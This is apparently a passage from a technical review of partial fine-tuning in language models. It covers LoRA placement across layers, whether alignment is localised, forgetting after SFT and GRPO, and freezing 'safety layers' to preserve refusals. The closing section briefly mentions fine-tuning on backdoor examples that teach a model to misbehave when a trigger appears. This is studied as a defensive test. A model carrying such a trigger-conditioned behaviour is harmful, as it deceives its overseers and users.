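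The type of matrix trained also matters. Thinking Machines Lab applied LoRA to Llama-3.1-8B's attention matrices at rank 256 (0.25 billion trained parameters) and to its feed-forward matrices at rank 128 (0.24 billion). The feed-forward version learned clearly better, and training the attention matrices as well brought no further gain. Tests on reasoning data and with reinforcement learning gave the same ordering. Anyone comparing layers should therefore train the same matrices in each.

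The number of depths can also matter more for one objective than another. *LARA* (2026) inserts small trained modules between frozen layers, usually six spread through the network, with 2.4 million weights in total. SFT benefited from modules at several depths, but for preference optimisation, a single module in the middle, with a sixth of the weights, did as well as all six. This fits the estimate that preference labels contain little information, although going from six modules to one changes both the number of weights and the number of depths.

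Training many other weights does not always make up for freezing an important region. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) froze one region of a vision-language model at a time during reinforcement learning and trained the rest with the same settings. Freezing the late layers made results substantially worse. The layers still being trained had far more weights than the capacity argument requires, so their position was probably the problem. In most text-only experiments, by contrast, late layers were the least useful to train.

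### Five layers at different depths

The placement experiments of Xu and colleagues come closer to isolating depth. They used the same LoRA configuration in every run and changed only the layers that received it. Their labels are easy to misread, because "top" and "bottom" refer to a layer's residual norm, an estimate of how much of the model's error that layer could correct:

$$\text{Res}_\ell = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_{\theta_\ell}\mathcal{L} \rVert_2}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma_\ell}}$$

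The numerator is the average size of the layer's gradient, and $\hat\sigma_\ell$ is the average squared size of its inputs. This norm fell with depth in all the models, so "top" means early layers and "bottom" means late ones. The table uses depth instead.

| Model and test | Early five | Middle five | Late five | Five spread evenly | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 7.9 | 8.8 | 8.0 | 8.6 | 20.2 |
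| Llama-2-7B, SVAMP | 5.0 | 7.0 | 10.7 | 8.7 | 39.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, MathQA | 22.6 | 23.3 | 22.9 | 24.3 | 25.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, HellaSwag | 87.6 | 88.5 | 85.0 | 88.3 | 92.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 75.8 | 70.0 | 61.3 | 68.4 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, SVAMP | 53.7 | 53.0 | 53.7 | 54.3 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, MathQA | 53.2 | 53.4 | 50.4 | 54.7 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, HellaSwag | 79.4 | 70.6 | 74.3 | 79.1 | 89.3 |

For Llama-2-7B on GSM8K, position made no measurable difference. The four placements scored within 1 point of each other, which is about the standard error of a difference between two scores, and all scored more than 11 points below LoRA applied to every layer. The gap was even larger on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems. Training more layers clearly helped, but the experiment can't show whether the gain came from training more weights or from spreading them over more layers.

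The capacity estimate does not settle this either. GSM8K's 7,500 training solutions would contain about a million bits if each had around 130 tokens. Rank-8 LoRA on all seven matrices of five Llama-2-7B layers has 3.1 million weights and could store about 6 million bits. On only the query and value matrices, it could store 1.3 million bits, which is barely enough. A third explanation is that the five-layer runs may have needed a higher learning rate, since training fewer layers at the same rate changes the model as a whole less. Raising the rank in the five layers about sixfold, to match the number of weights in the all-layer run, and searching for the best learning rate would test all three explanations.

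Qwen3-8B gave a very different result on GSM8K. Training the early five layers beat training every layer by 5.5 points, more than three standard errors, and beat training the late five by 14.6 points. Here position clearly mattered more than the number of trained weights, at least with this learning rate.

That win may be less impressive than it looks, because the table omits the untrained model's score. Morris and colleagues report that training a single parameter brought Qwen3-8B to about 82% on GSM8K, roughly 5 points above its starting score. That implies a starting score of about 77%, higher than every Qwen score on GSM8K in the table. The two papers may have used different prompts, but quite possibly all the runs in the table made the model worse, and training the early layers did the least damage.

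On the other three Qwen tests, no five-layer placement matched training every layer. The middle layers did worst on HellaSwag, which is large enough to make even 2-point differences reliable. The best position changed from task to task within one model, which is a problem for any rule that always trains layers at the same depth.

The results for GPT-2, an older and smaller model, were more consistent. Xu and colleagues trained LoRA in four layers on three tasks that turn structured data into sentences, and scored the output by its similarity to human-written sentences.

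| Model and task | Early four | Middle four | Late four | Spread evenly | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, DART | 2.01 | 2.41 | 1.50 | 2.34 | 2.18 |
| GPT-2 Medium, E2E | 1.74 | 2.16 | 1.66 | 2.26 | 1.96 |
| GPT-2 Medium, WebNLG | 2.62 | 2.86 | 1.35 | 2.75 | 2.57 |
| GPT-2 Large, DART | 2.40 | 2.53 | 1.82 | 2.55 | 2.52 |
| GPT-2 Large, E2E | 2.20 | 2.38 | 1.99 | 2.33 | 2.34 |
| GPT-2 Large, WebNLG | 2.98 | 3.29 | 1.89 | 3.11 | 3.25 |

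When the number of trained weights was the same, the late layers did worst in all six comparisons. The middle layers did best in four and evenly spread layers in the other two. But random layers came within 2% of the middle ones on GPT-2 Large, so avoiding a block of late layers mattered much more than finding the best set.

Xu and colleagues suggest that early layers did worse than middle ones in GPT-2 because the early layers' inputs are small and vary along only a few directions. The early layers could in theory correct more of the error, but the correction is harder to learn. If that is right, part of the disadvantage comes from the optimiser and might shrink with a learning rate chosen for those layers.

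They also give a theoretical argument for spreading the trained layers out. Suppose the loss near the starting point is a quadratic function of the weights. Let $\Delta_\ell$ be the reduction in loss from training layer $\ell$ alone, and $\rho_S$ the strength of the interactions among the layers in a set $S$, on a scale where 0 means none and values stay below 1. The reduction from training the whole set then satisfies

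$$\Delta(S) \ge \frac{1}{1+\rho_S}\sum_{\ell \in S}\Delta_\ell$$

If neighbouring layers interact more strongly than distant ones, spreading out the selected layers lowers $\rho_S$ and raises the guaranteed reduction. But this guarantee is only a lower bound, and the same calculation gives an upper bound with $1-\rho_S$ in place of $1+\rho_S$, so strongly interacting layers could also achieve more together than separately. Evenly spread layers were never the worst placement in either table, so they are a sensible default when nothing is known about the task.

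On Qwen3-8B, the late layers were again the fastest to train. Training the late five was 55% to 75% faster than training all the layers, compared with 32% to 45% faster for the early five.

### The same budget divided unevenly

The opposite approach is to train every layer and vary how many weights each one gets. In *When Gradient Importance Lies*, Sawant used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, with LoRA in all 28 layers. The uniform version gave each layer rank 32, for a total rank of 896. A second version divided the same total in proportion to each layer's gradient, and a third divided it at random. All three had 36.9 million trained weights.

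| How the ranks were divided | Ranks | Trained weights | Problems solved, of 200 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0 | 132 | 66.0% |
| Uniform | 32 | 36.9 million | 149 | 74.5% |
| By gradient | 20–40 | 36.9 million | 140 | 70.0% |
| At random | 16–48 | 36.9 million | 135 | 67.5% |
| By gradient, smaller budget | 12–31 | 25.8 million | 130 | 65.0% |

The version that divided the budget evenly scored highest, but it beat the version that followed the gradient by only nine problems, about one standard error, and each version had one run. Even the uniform version's gain over the untrained model is slightly under two standard errors. All four training runs also reached nearly the same reward, with 74% to 77% of answers correct. Sawant suggests that uneven ranks harmed performance on new problems, but the simplest explanation is that the versions did not really differ.

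The smaller budget's poor score is also hard to attribute to a lack of trained weights. It has 25.8 million, and rank-1 LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B matched full tuning with less than an eighth as many in experiments by Thinking Machines Lab.

The random version is not a clean control either. Sawant describes it as a reshuffling of the gradient-based ranks, which should leave the range at 20 to 40, but its reported ranks run from 16 to 48. Its lower score could be due to these more uneven ranks rather than the lack of guidance from gradients.

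Layers given a higher rank produced a larger share of the total gradient, even when the ranks were random. The correlation between rank and gradient share was 0.97. Sawant calls this amplification and concludes that rank determines a layer's apparent importance.

The way the gradient is calculated may explain most of this effect. Sawant scaled each layer's addition by a constant 2, so the gradient for $B$ is $2\,\delta (Ax)^\top$, where $\delta$ is the gradient at the matrix's output. The vector $Ax$ has one entry for each unit of rank, and the entries have similar sizes, so the gradient's norm should grow with the square root of the rank. This predicts the reported changes quite well.

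| Layer | Rank, uniform → new | Gradient share at rank 32 | Predicted share | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18, by gradient | 32 → 40 | 4.53% | 5.06% | 5.12% |
| 24, by gradient | 32 → 20 | 2.23% | 1.76% | 1.71% |
| 1, random | 32 → 48 | 3.09% | 3.78% | 4.21% |
| 10, random | 32 → 16 | 3.93% | 2.78% | 2.85% |

Sawant considered this objection and found the same effect among query matrices, which have the same dimensions in every layer. But their LoRA additions still had different ranks, so the comparison still reflected the number of trained parameters as well as the layers' positions. Dividing each layer's squared gradient by its number of trained weights, as GRASS does, would remove most of the effect.

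### A design that separates the factors

A better experiment would vary the position of the layers and the number of trained parameters independently. LoRA makes this possible because a higher rank can offset a smaller number of layers. In Llama-2-7B, for example, rank 4 in eight layers trains as many parameters as rank 1 in all 32.

| Layers with LoRA | 2.5 million weights | 10 million weights | 40 million weights |
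|---|---|---|---|
| Each of four blocks of eight adjacent layers | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
| Eight layers spread evenly | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
| Eight random layers, three different draws | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
| All 32 layers | Rank 1 | Rank 4 | Rank 16 |

Runs in the same column train the same number of weights, so the differences between them come from which layers those weights are in. Runs in the same row train the same layers and differ only in the number of weights. If the late block lags at rank 4, its result at rank 64 shows whether more weights can make up for a poor position. The evenly spread and random sets show whether training layers at several depths helps, and whether any chosen block is better than a random choice of layers.

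Each combination needs its own learning-rate search. Thinking Machines Lab found that dividing LoRA's low-rank update by its rank makes the best learning rate nearly independent of rank, changing it by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. The search would therefore matter most when comparing layers at different depths or different numbers of layers. It should use validation problems separate from the test problems, so that the settings are not chosen using the test scores.

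The table has 27 combinations. Testing each at five learning rates would take 135 runs, and two more seeds at each combination's best rate would add 54, for 189 in total. This is feasible for a small model, and the same runs could then be repeated for SFT, DPO and GRPO. Every comparison should include the untrained model and a fully tuned one whose learning rate is chosen with the same care.

Two additional runs in each column would test changing subsets. The first would redraw its eight layers during training and use the same rank as the fixed sets, so it would train the same number of parameters at any moment. The second would also redraw its layers but use a quarter of that rank, so it would match the fixed sets in total parameters trained once all 32 layers had been selected. If the first run beat the fixed sets and the second did not, the advantage of changing layers would probably come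 from training more parameters in total. If both beat the fixed sets, it would more likely come from training more layers.

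## Does successful partial training show where alignment resides?

When training only a few layers achieves nearly all the gain of full tuning, it shows that those layers are sufficient, but not that alignment resides in them. It does not establish necessity, which means that freezing those layers and training everything else loses much of the gain. Nor does it establish location, which means that full tuning makes most of its change there.

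Partial training shows only whether training the chosen layers is enough to reproduce full alignment tuning. An experimenter has to freeze those layers and train the rest to test whether they are necessary, and has to compare a fully tuned model with its starting point to test where alignment resides.

### How one layer can do another's work

The quadratic approximation that Xu and colleagues used to argue for spreading out the trained layers also shows why the three claims come apart. Let $\theta$ be the change in the weights from their pretrained values, $g$ the gradient at the start, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. Near the starting point, the loss is roughly

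$$Q(\theta) = Q(0) + g^\top\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta^\top H\theta$$

If only the layers in a set $S$ can change, the loss is lowest where $g_S + H_{SS}\theta_S = 0$. Solving for $\theta_S$ and substituting it back gives the gain from training those layers:

$$\Delta(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, g_S^\top H_{SS}^{-1} g_S$$

The diagonal blocks of $H$ give each layer's curvature, which is how fast the layer's gradient changes as its own weights change. The other blocks give the coupling between layers, which is how a change in one layer's weights alters another layer's gradient.

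Take two layers with one weight each, both with a gradient of 1 and a curvature of 1, and let the coupling between them be $c$. Training one layer lowers the loss by 1/2, and training both lowers it by $1/(1+c)$. One layer alone therefore recovers

$$\frac{1/2}{1/(1+c)} = \frac{1+c}{2}$$

of the full gain. Without coupling, each layer recovers half. At $c = 0.9$, either layer recovers 95%, although full tuning changes both equally, by 0.53. A layer trained alone changes by 1 instead, which makes up for most of what the other would have done. Someone who trained only the first layer could conclude that the gain resides there, and someone who trained only the second could conclude the opposite.

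Varying the gradients, curvatures and coupling separates all three claims.

| Two-layer example | Layer | Gain when trained alone | Gain lost by freezing it | Its change in full tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gradients, $c = 0.9$ | Either | 95% | 5% | 0.53 |
| Equal gradients, $c = -0.9$ | Either | 5% | 95% | 10 |
| Gradients 0.9 and 1, $c = 0.9$ | First | 81% | 0% | 0 |
| | Second | 100% | 19% | 1 |
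| Gradients 190 and 1, curvatures 1,900 and 1, $c = 0$ | First | 95% | 95% | 0.1 |
| | Second | 5% | 5% | 1 |

In the third example, full tuning leaves the first layer unchanged, yet training that layer alone recovers 81% of the gain. In the last example, the second layer changes ten times as much as the first but contributes almost nothing. The only certain connection between how much a layer changes and whether it matters is that a necessary layer must change at least slightly in full tuning, since otherwise freezing it would have no effect.

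With more layers, a small subset can recover most of the full gain. Suppose 32 layers each have a gradient and curvature of 1, with a coupling of 0.5 between every pair. Full tuning then changes all 32 by the same amount, yet training any single layer recovers 52% of the full gain, any two recover 69%, and any eight recover 92%. Without coupling, the fractions recovered by each layer alone would add up to exactly 100%, so when several single layers each recover most of the gain from reinforcement learning, their contributions must overlap.

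Xu and colleagues also work out what freezing a layer costs. Let $R$ be all the other layers. Once those have reached their best values, the gradient left over in layer $\ell$ is

$$\tilde{g}_\ell = g_\ell - H_{\ell R}H_{RR}^{-1}g_R$$

If no gradient remains at layer $\ell$ after the other layers are trained, they have absorbed everything it could contribute, and freezing it does not raise the loss. Otherwise, freezing it raises the loss in proportion to the square of the remaining gradient. Strong coupling shrinks this gradient but makes a gradient of a given size add more loss. At $c = 0.9$, the remaining gradient is 0.1 and adds 0.026 to the loss, about five times what the same gradient would add in an uncoupled layer.

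Real training differs from this picture in several ways. The approximation holds only for small changes around the pretrained model, and it assumes a loss surface that curves upwards in every direction. Ordinary LoRA violates that assumption at the start of training, because changing $A$ has no effect on the loss when $B$ is zero. The formulas compare the best achievable losses, so they ignore learning rates and stopping times, and a lower loss may not mean better answers. They prove that compensation is possible, but only experiments can show how much occurs in a real model.

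### Where reinforcement learning changes the weights

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after tuning, counting a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning (in which they include DPO) changed roughly 5% to 30% of the weights, whereas SFT changed 85% to 94%. The changed weights were spread almost evenly over the layers and over the matrices within them. Only the normalisation weights, which rescale vectors between the other operations, hardly changed.

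Mukherjee and colleagues took the even spread of updates across layers to suggest that reproducing a fully tuned model's behaviour requires updating every layer. They inferred where updates are necessary from where they occur, and the single-layer experiments with reinforcement learning contradict that conclusion, at least for benchmark scores.

Their next experiment tested whether training only some of the weights was enough. They recorded which weights had changed in a full run, returned to the starting model, and trained only those weights. With DPO, the average over five reasoning and knowledge tests was 41.9%, compared with 40.3% for full tuning. With PRIME, a reinforcement-learning method that also rewards intermediate steps, the model scored 72.2% on MATH-500, compared with 69.8% for full tuning. The gains are too small to suggest that training the subset is better, but freezing the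 other weights did not lower either score.

They also report that the two training runs ended with nearly the same weights. In the PRIME comparison, 90.5% of the weights matched to within 0.00001. Most of that agreement is automatic, because the weights outside the subset barely moved in the full run and were frozen in the partial one. The subset held between 20% and 30% of the weights, so the 9.5% that differed were about a third to a half of the weights trained in the partial run. All the weights matched to within 0.0001, but this looser test is informative only if full tuning moved many weights by more than that.

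Partial training can also succeed with weights other than the ones full tuning changes. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) drew 20 random sets of weights, each containing 1% of the model, and trained each set separately with GRPO. They used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights on mathematics and name sorting. Nearly all the sets matched or beat full tuning. Any two sets overlapped only about as much as chance predicts, with a Jaccard similarity of about 0.005. If full tuning visibly changes a fifth of the weights, about four fifths of each random set must have been weights that it does not visibly change.

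Random selection stopped working well once it was down to around 0.01% of the weights. This may explain why Sehanobish and Lovering's random LoRA entries failed in Qwen base models, since 50,000 entries is less than 0.002% of a 3-billion-weight model. For supervised training, *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) had already reported that tuning small random subsets of weights gave accuracy comparable to full tuning.

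Rounding complicates the claim that alignment resides in particular layers, because a weight can receive a gradient at every step and still appear unchanged. These models usually run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that rounds away any change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) uses a learning rate of 0.000003. A typical Adam step at that rate is also about 0.000003, so the weight would need around 26 steps in the same direction to cross the threshold. The paper reports that about 99% of weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, even though about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same.

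Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, compared changes in the high-precision master weights of a 30-billion-weight model with changes in their bfloat16 copies during GRPO training. Each step changed 99.5% of the master weights but only 0.6% of the bfloat16 copies. In an 8-bit format, the share fell to 0.07%. About 94% of the weight matrices and vectors still contained at least one change that survived rounding, so the surviving changes were sparse within matrices but not confined to a few layers.

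Small changes add up over a run, so more weights eventually change enough to survive rounding. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a test suited to bfloat16 and found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged in released models. Raising the learning rate removed most of this sparsity. They argue that rounding exaggerates a real preference for certain weights. In the layer they examined, five reinforcement-learning runs from the same model, with different data and algorithms, changed overlapping sets of weights. The Jaccard similarity was about 0.58, compared with the 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The preference is real but moderate, and the percentage of weights counted as changed depends partly on the number format.

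### Do late layers change most because of gradient size?

Researchers get different evidence about where alignment resides when they measure the vectors inside the model instead of its weights. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) fine-tuned 15 models with up to 6.9 billion weights and measured how far the vectors moved at seven depths. In 189 of 190 runs under the usual kinds of training, the movement increased towards the output.

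That count overstates how general the pattern is. The 190 runs are split equally among five training set-ups, two of which favour change in the later layers by design. One froze the first half of the layers, and the other used lower learning rates for layers closer to the input. These two set-ups account for 76 runs, but the other 114 still show the pattern almost without exception.

Billa then tested whether larger updates in late layers were responsible. After every training step, he rescaled each layer's update to one thousandth of the size of that layer's weights without changing the update's direction. The table shows how steeply the change in the vectors rose with depth when the models trained on next-token prediction. In sequential models, the feed-forward part receives the attention part's output, while in parallel models both parts receive the same input.

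| Model | Design | Slope, usual training | Slope, equal updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | Sequential | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Sequential | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Pythia-160m | Parallel | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| OPT-1.3B | Sequential | 0.18–0.22 | 0.10 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Parallel | 0.13–0.17 | 0.27 |

Update size explains the whole pattern in the smallest Pythia model, some of it in CodeGen and OPT-1.3B, and none of it in the others. The difference between the two designs also disappears in the larger models. Merchant and colleagues' suspicion about gradients was therefore right for some models, but not in general.

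A slope that remains under the equal-update control still doesn't show that late layers need training, because late vectors also accumulate the effects of changes in earlier layers. Billa tried this control only on models with up to 1.4 billion weights and did not test instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback. In Nagar and Tan's small GRPO experiment, the late layers' vectors stayed comparatively stable, so late change is not universal.

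### Points of leverage

Nepal and colleagues asked which layers a finished model depends on. They set all attention and feed-forward weights in one layer to zero, so the layer added nothing to the residual stream, and tested the model on mathematics. They repeated this for every layer in four versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, an instruction-tuned model, one trained on a stronger model's outputs, and one trained with reinforcement learning.

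The same layers were critical in every version. In Qwen, removing layer 23 of 28 did the most damage, and in Llama it was layers 15 and 18 of 32. Removing a critical layer cut accuracy on mathematics by 60% to 80%, although Qwen without layer 23 still wrote fluently. On TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, removing a layer cut accuracy by at most 10% to 30%, except for a few layers at the ends of the network that the models need for any task.

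The base models already depended on these layers, so pretraining must have made them critical. A layer can be critical without needing to change during tuning, because freezing it preserves its computation, whereas setting it to zero removes it.

The finding suggests that partial training works by finding places where a small change helps the model make better use of what it learned in pretraining. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, training 13 parameters raised Qwen's mathematics scores. Those parameters could not contain a mathematical skill, but they could make the model use an existing one more reliably.

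The best layer to train is not necessarily the critical layer, the one whose removal does the most damage. Qwen2.5-7B's critical layer, layer 23, is more than 80% of the way through the network, while the best single layers for reinforcement learning in the Qwen families were reportedly at 39% to 47% of depth. If that range holds for Qwen2.5-7B, the best layer to train is about ten layers before layer 23.

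### What a failed run means

If training a set of layers fails, that shows at most that the set was not sufficient under that training recipe. The layers may still be necessary. With a coupling of −0.9, for instance, training either layer alone achieves little, and freezing either one loses almost the whole gain. Failure also has at least four possible causes, each with a different remedy.

| Possible cause | What should help |
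|---|---|
| Too few trained weights | A higher LoRA rank in the same layers |
| Poor conditioning | More steps, or an optimiser that rescales the layer's inputs |
| Too little computation after the trained layers | Training earlier layers, or letting the model write out its steps |
| A badly tuned run | A separate learning-rate search and several seeds |

Poor conditioning means a layer's inputs vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. Suppose a layer has to learn a correction that depends on a direction with variance $\lambda$. In a simple linear model, each step of gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the remaining error in that direction by $1 - \eta\lambda$. The largest variance limits how high $\eta$ can go. If $\eta = 1/\lambda_{\max}$, a direction with 1% of the largest variance needs 69 steps to halve its error. Xu and colleagues suspected this problem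 in GPT-2's early layers. Noise also does more damage in low-variance directions, because the layer needs large weights to use them.

In the experiments by Adewuyi and colleagues, a badly chosen learning rate, such as the one used for full tuning, could easily have made the random subsets seem to lack capacity. Full tuning used a rate of 0.000001, but the 1% subsets needed 0.0001, a hundred times as high, and the 0.1% subsets needed 0.001. The random subsets also collapsed during training more often than full tuning did, so a single failed run would be weak evidence of missing capacity. The same caution applies to the runs that trained only the first or only the last layer, which Adewuyi and colleagues report did worse than a random subset.

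Tests of whether layers are necessary have this problem too. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* reports harm from freezing late layers, which is more direct evidence of necessity than most text-only experiments offer. But the remaining layers might have compensated better with a learning rate chosen for them.

A layer with a small gradient isn't necessarily dispensable. If weights don't interact, the gain from training one weight is $g^2/2h$, where $g$ is its gradient and $h$ is its curvature, so a weight with half the gradient and a tenth of the curvature of another offers two and a half times the gain. *When Gradient Importance Lies* also suggests that layers with small gradients may handle things like output format and numerical precision, which the model already does well and loses only when those layers have too little capacity. The accuracy differences behind that suggestion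 were within the range of chance.

### The case for localisation

A defender of localisation can accept that layers compensate for one another and still cite the stability of the results. ILA's rankings were almost as stable across datasets as across random seeds, and the best single layers for reinforcement learning were near the middle of the network across tasks and algorithms. If any layer would suffice, the best ones should vary from task to task.

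This counts against the idea that all layers are interchangeable. It doesn't show that the highly ranked layers contain the learned behaviour, because a pretrained model can also have layers where changes consistently have a large effect. In *The Path Not Taken*, different runs tended to change the same weights, but this overlap depended on how the pretrained model represented its computation. The overlap disappeared when Zhu, Zhang and colleagues rotated weight matrices in a way that left the model's outputs the same. A rotation doesn't move anything to another layer, so this result weakens claims about particular weights more than claims about particular layers.

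The defender's better evidence comes from interventions on finished models, which involve no further training. *Alignment is Localized* found the largest effects on preferences in the middle layers. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studied how post-training changes a model's response to biasing cues in the prompt. It copied attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, from one version of a model into another. In the Tulu models, replacing the patterns in a group of middle layers and one other layer transferred 88% to 89% of the difference between versions. Sets of six layers chosen at random from the rest always transferred less than 30%.

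The comparison with random layer sets, a control that many partial-training experiments lack, makes this result good evidence of a particular mechanism at a particular depth. The paper's interpretation is that pretraining built the mechanism and post-training adjusted it, which also fits the idea of leverage.

In finished models too, layers can be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary for it, or vice versa. *Represented but misread* (2026) combined early layers from one version of a model with later layers from another, and measured how sensitively the resulting model judged short chats.

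| Early layers | Later layers | Apertus | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | −0.23 | −0.07 |
| SFT | SFT | −0.73 | +0.38 |
| Base (first 8 in Apertus, first 4 in OLMo 2) | SFT | −0.27 | +0.10 |
| SFT (first 8) | Base | −0.31 | −0.07 |
| SFT (first 16) | Base | −0.70 | +0.27 |

Restoring the base model's early layers in the tuned model removed most of the effect of SFT, so the changes in those layers were necessary. They were not sufficient, because putting the first eight tuned layers into the base model produced little or none of the effect. Running only one of these tests and inferring the other result from it would have led to the wrong conclusion.

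The same paper also located a difference by position in the prompt rather than by layer. In a separate test, swapping the two versions' internal vectors for the text being judged changed nothing, while swapping the vectors for the question that followed it transferred the whole difference, in both directions. Post-training had changed how the model used its representation of the text when answering, so looking only at which layers had changed would have missed the clearest part of the result.

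*Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) ran a similar check by giving the late layers of base and tuned models internal vectors from either model's earlier layers. In all five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, with 4 to 32 billion weights, the tuned late layers had more effect when the vectors came from the tuned model's own earlier layers. This dependence was close to zero in models with further pretraining on code or biomedical text. A change that appears in the late layers of an instruction-tuned model can therefore depend on the vectors its earlier layers produce.

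Interventions of this kind also leave the other layers unchanged, so they can't measure compensation. In the two-layer example with equal gradients and a coupling of 0.9, copying one layer's change from the fully tuned model into the base model gives 74% of the full gain, while training that layer alone gives 95%. If the gradients are instead 0.9 and 1, copying the first layer's change gives nothing, because full tuning did not change that layer, but training it alone gives 81%.

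The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that some behaviours depend on a mechanism at a particular depth. The swapped attention patterns support this for cues, and the critical layers identified by Nepal and colleagues support it for mathematics. But training at one depth can change a mechanism at another. For example, Jin and colleagues improved a middle-layer computation by training a small addition at layer 6.

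## Does an equal score mean an equal model?

Two models can have the same score and still get different questions right. Suppose the partially trained model alone answers a share $b$ of the questions correctly, and the fully tuned model alone answers a share $c$. Their scores differ by $b - c$, but their results differ on a share $b + c$ of the questions. Two models that both score 70% could therefore differ on as many as 60% of the questions.

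A score also covers only what its benchmark tests. LISA beat full tuning of Llama-2-70B on MT-Bench but fell 6 points short of it on GSM8K. Zhu and colleagues added an early layer and trained it with DPO. The resulting model matched full DPO on MT-Bench's first turn but did worse on the second turn than it had before DPO. Most experiments on partial training don't measure what the model forgot, whether it still refuses harmful requests, or how it behaves on prompts unlike its training data.

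### What training makes a model forget

Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, trained OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on school-level mathematics questions, once with GRPO, where the model learned from its own answers, and once with SFT, where it learned to reproduce solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Both runs trained all the weights. The researchers then repeated SFT twice with parts of the model frozen. One run froze the feed-forward parts of the middle layers, which earlier research had linked to factual recall. The other trained only the query and key matrices, which determine how much attention each token pays to earlier ones.

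The table shows accuracy in percent. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. The SFT runs made three passes over the data and the GRPO run made one.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | SFT | SFT, middle feed-forward parts frozen | SFT, queries and keys only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 35 | 40 | 42 | 42 | 34 |
| GSM8K | 80 | 78 | 56 | 64 | 78 |
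| GPQA Diamond | 27 | 28 | 25 | 36 | 26 |
| MMLU | 62 | 59 | 58 | 57 | 56 |
| MMLU-Pro | 18 | 17 | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| IFEval | 68 | 47 | 33 | 36 | 26 |

GRPO and SFT look equivalent on MATH-500, since a gap of 2 points on 500 problems is within the noise. On GSM8K they are 22 points apart. The model did well on GSM8K only when the prompt included worked examples, and Rajani and colleagues suspect that SFT damaged its ability to use them, so the gap may not reflect a loss of arithmetic.

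GRPO did less damage than SFT, but it still lowered the model's score by 21 points on IFEval, the only test of instruction following in the table. Part of that drop may come from the answer format. The tests reused the system prompt from training, which tells the model to write out its reasoning before the answer, and the extra text can break a rule such as a word limit.

Freezing the middle feed-forward parts gave exactly the same MATH-500 score as full SFT. The partly frozen model scored 8 points higher on GSM8K and 11 points higher on GPQA Diamond, but slightly lower on MMLU and MMLU-Pro. If freezing had protected stored facts, MMLU should have improved too. The GPQA gain is less certain than it looks, because the test has only 198 questions and the gain is a little over two standard errors. Training only the queries and keys kept GSM8K almost intact but did not improve MATH-500, and IFEval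 fell furthest of all. Rajani and colleagues call the freezing results inconclusive.

Rajani and colleagues chose what to freeze by measuring where each method had changed the weights. Both methods changed the query and key matrices most, especially in the middle layers, and SFT also made large changes to the feed-forward parts of those layers. SFT's changes were roughly 40 to 50 times the size of GRPO's. Its learning rate was 50 times as high, which could explain nearly all of the difference in size, but not the different pattern across matrices. The researchers tried higher learning rates with GRPO, but training became unstable.

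In their interpretation, GRPO amplifies abilities the model already has, while SFT replaces old abilities with new ones. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2026) supports this with a different method. It added reasoning mechanisms to base models and trained a classifier to control when each one is active. These hybrids closed about 76% of the gap between base and reasoning models when the reasoning model was trained with reinforcement learning, but only 11% when it was trained with SFT.

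The practical difference can be small, though. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) trained Qwen3 models of six sizes to call software tools, then tested them on datasets not used in their training. GRPO did best in 29 of 54 such settings and SFT in 19, but GRPO's average advantage was under one point.

A check for forgetting after partial training has to use several kinds of test. Zhao and colleagues' perplexity check after middle-layer training, for example, could have missed a loss of instruction following, because a model can predict text well without that ability.

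### Freezing a band of safety layers

If alignment were located in a few layers, freezing those layers should protect it from later training. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, first released in 2024, proposed freezing layers to preserve refusals. It identifies a band of consecutive middle layers in two steps. The first compares the model's internal vectors for ordinary and harmful prompts. In the earliest layers, an ordinary prompt's vector is about as similar to a harmful prompt's as to another ordinary prompt's, and the band begins where the two similarities start to differ. The second step scales the weights in a candidate band up or down, counts how many harmless but alarming-sounding requests the model refuses, and sets the band's limits where scaling affects those refusals most.

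The published bands of layers are 6 to 12 of 32 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6 to 14 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-Chat, 6 to 11 of 18 in Gemma-2B and 11 to 15 of 32 in Phi-3-mini. Freezing these layers during later fine-tuning largely preserved refusals that full fine-tuning destroyed. But the later fine-tuning in those tests used ordinary instructions or backdoor examples, which teach a model to misbehave when the input contains a trigger.

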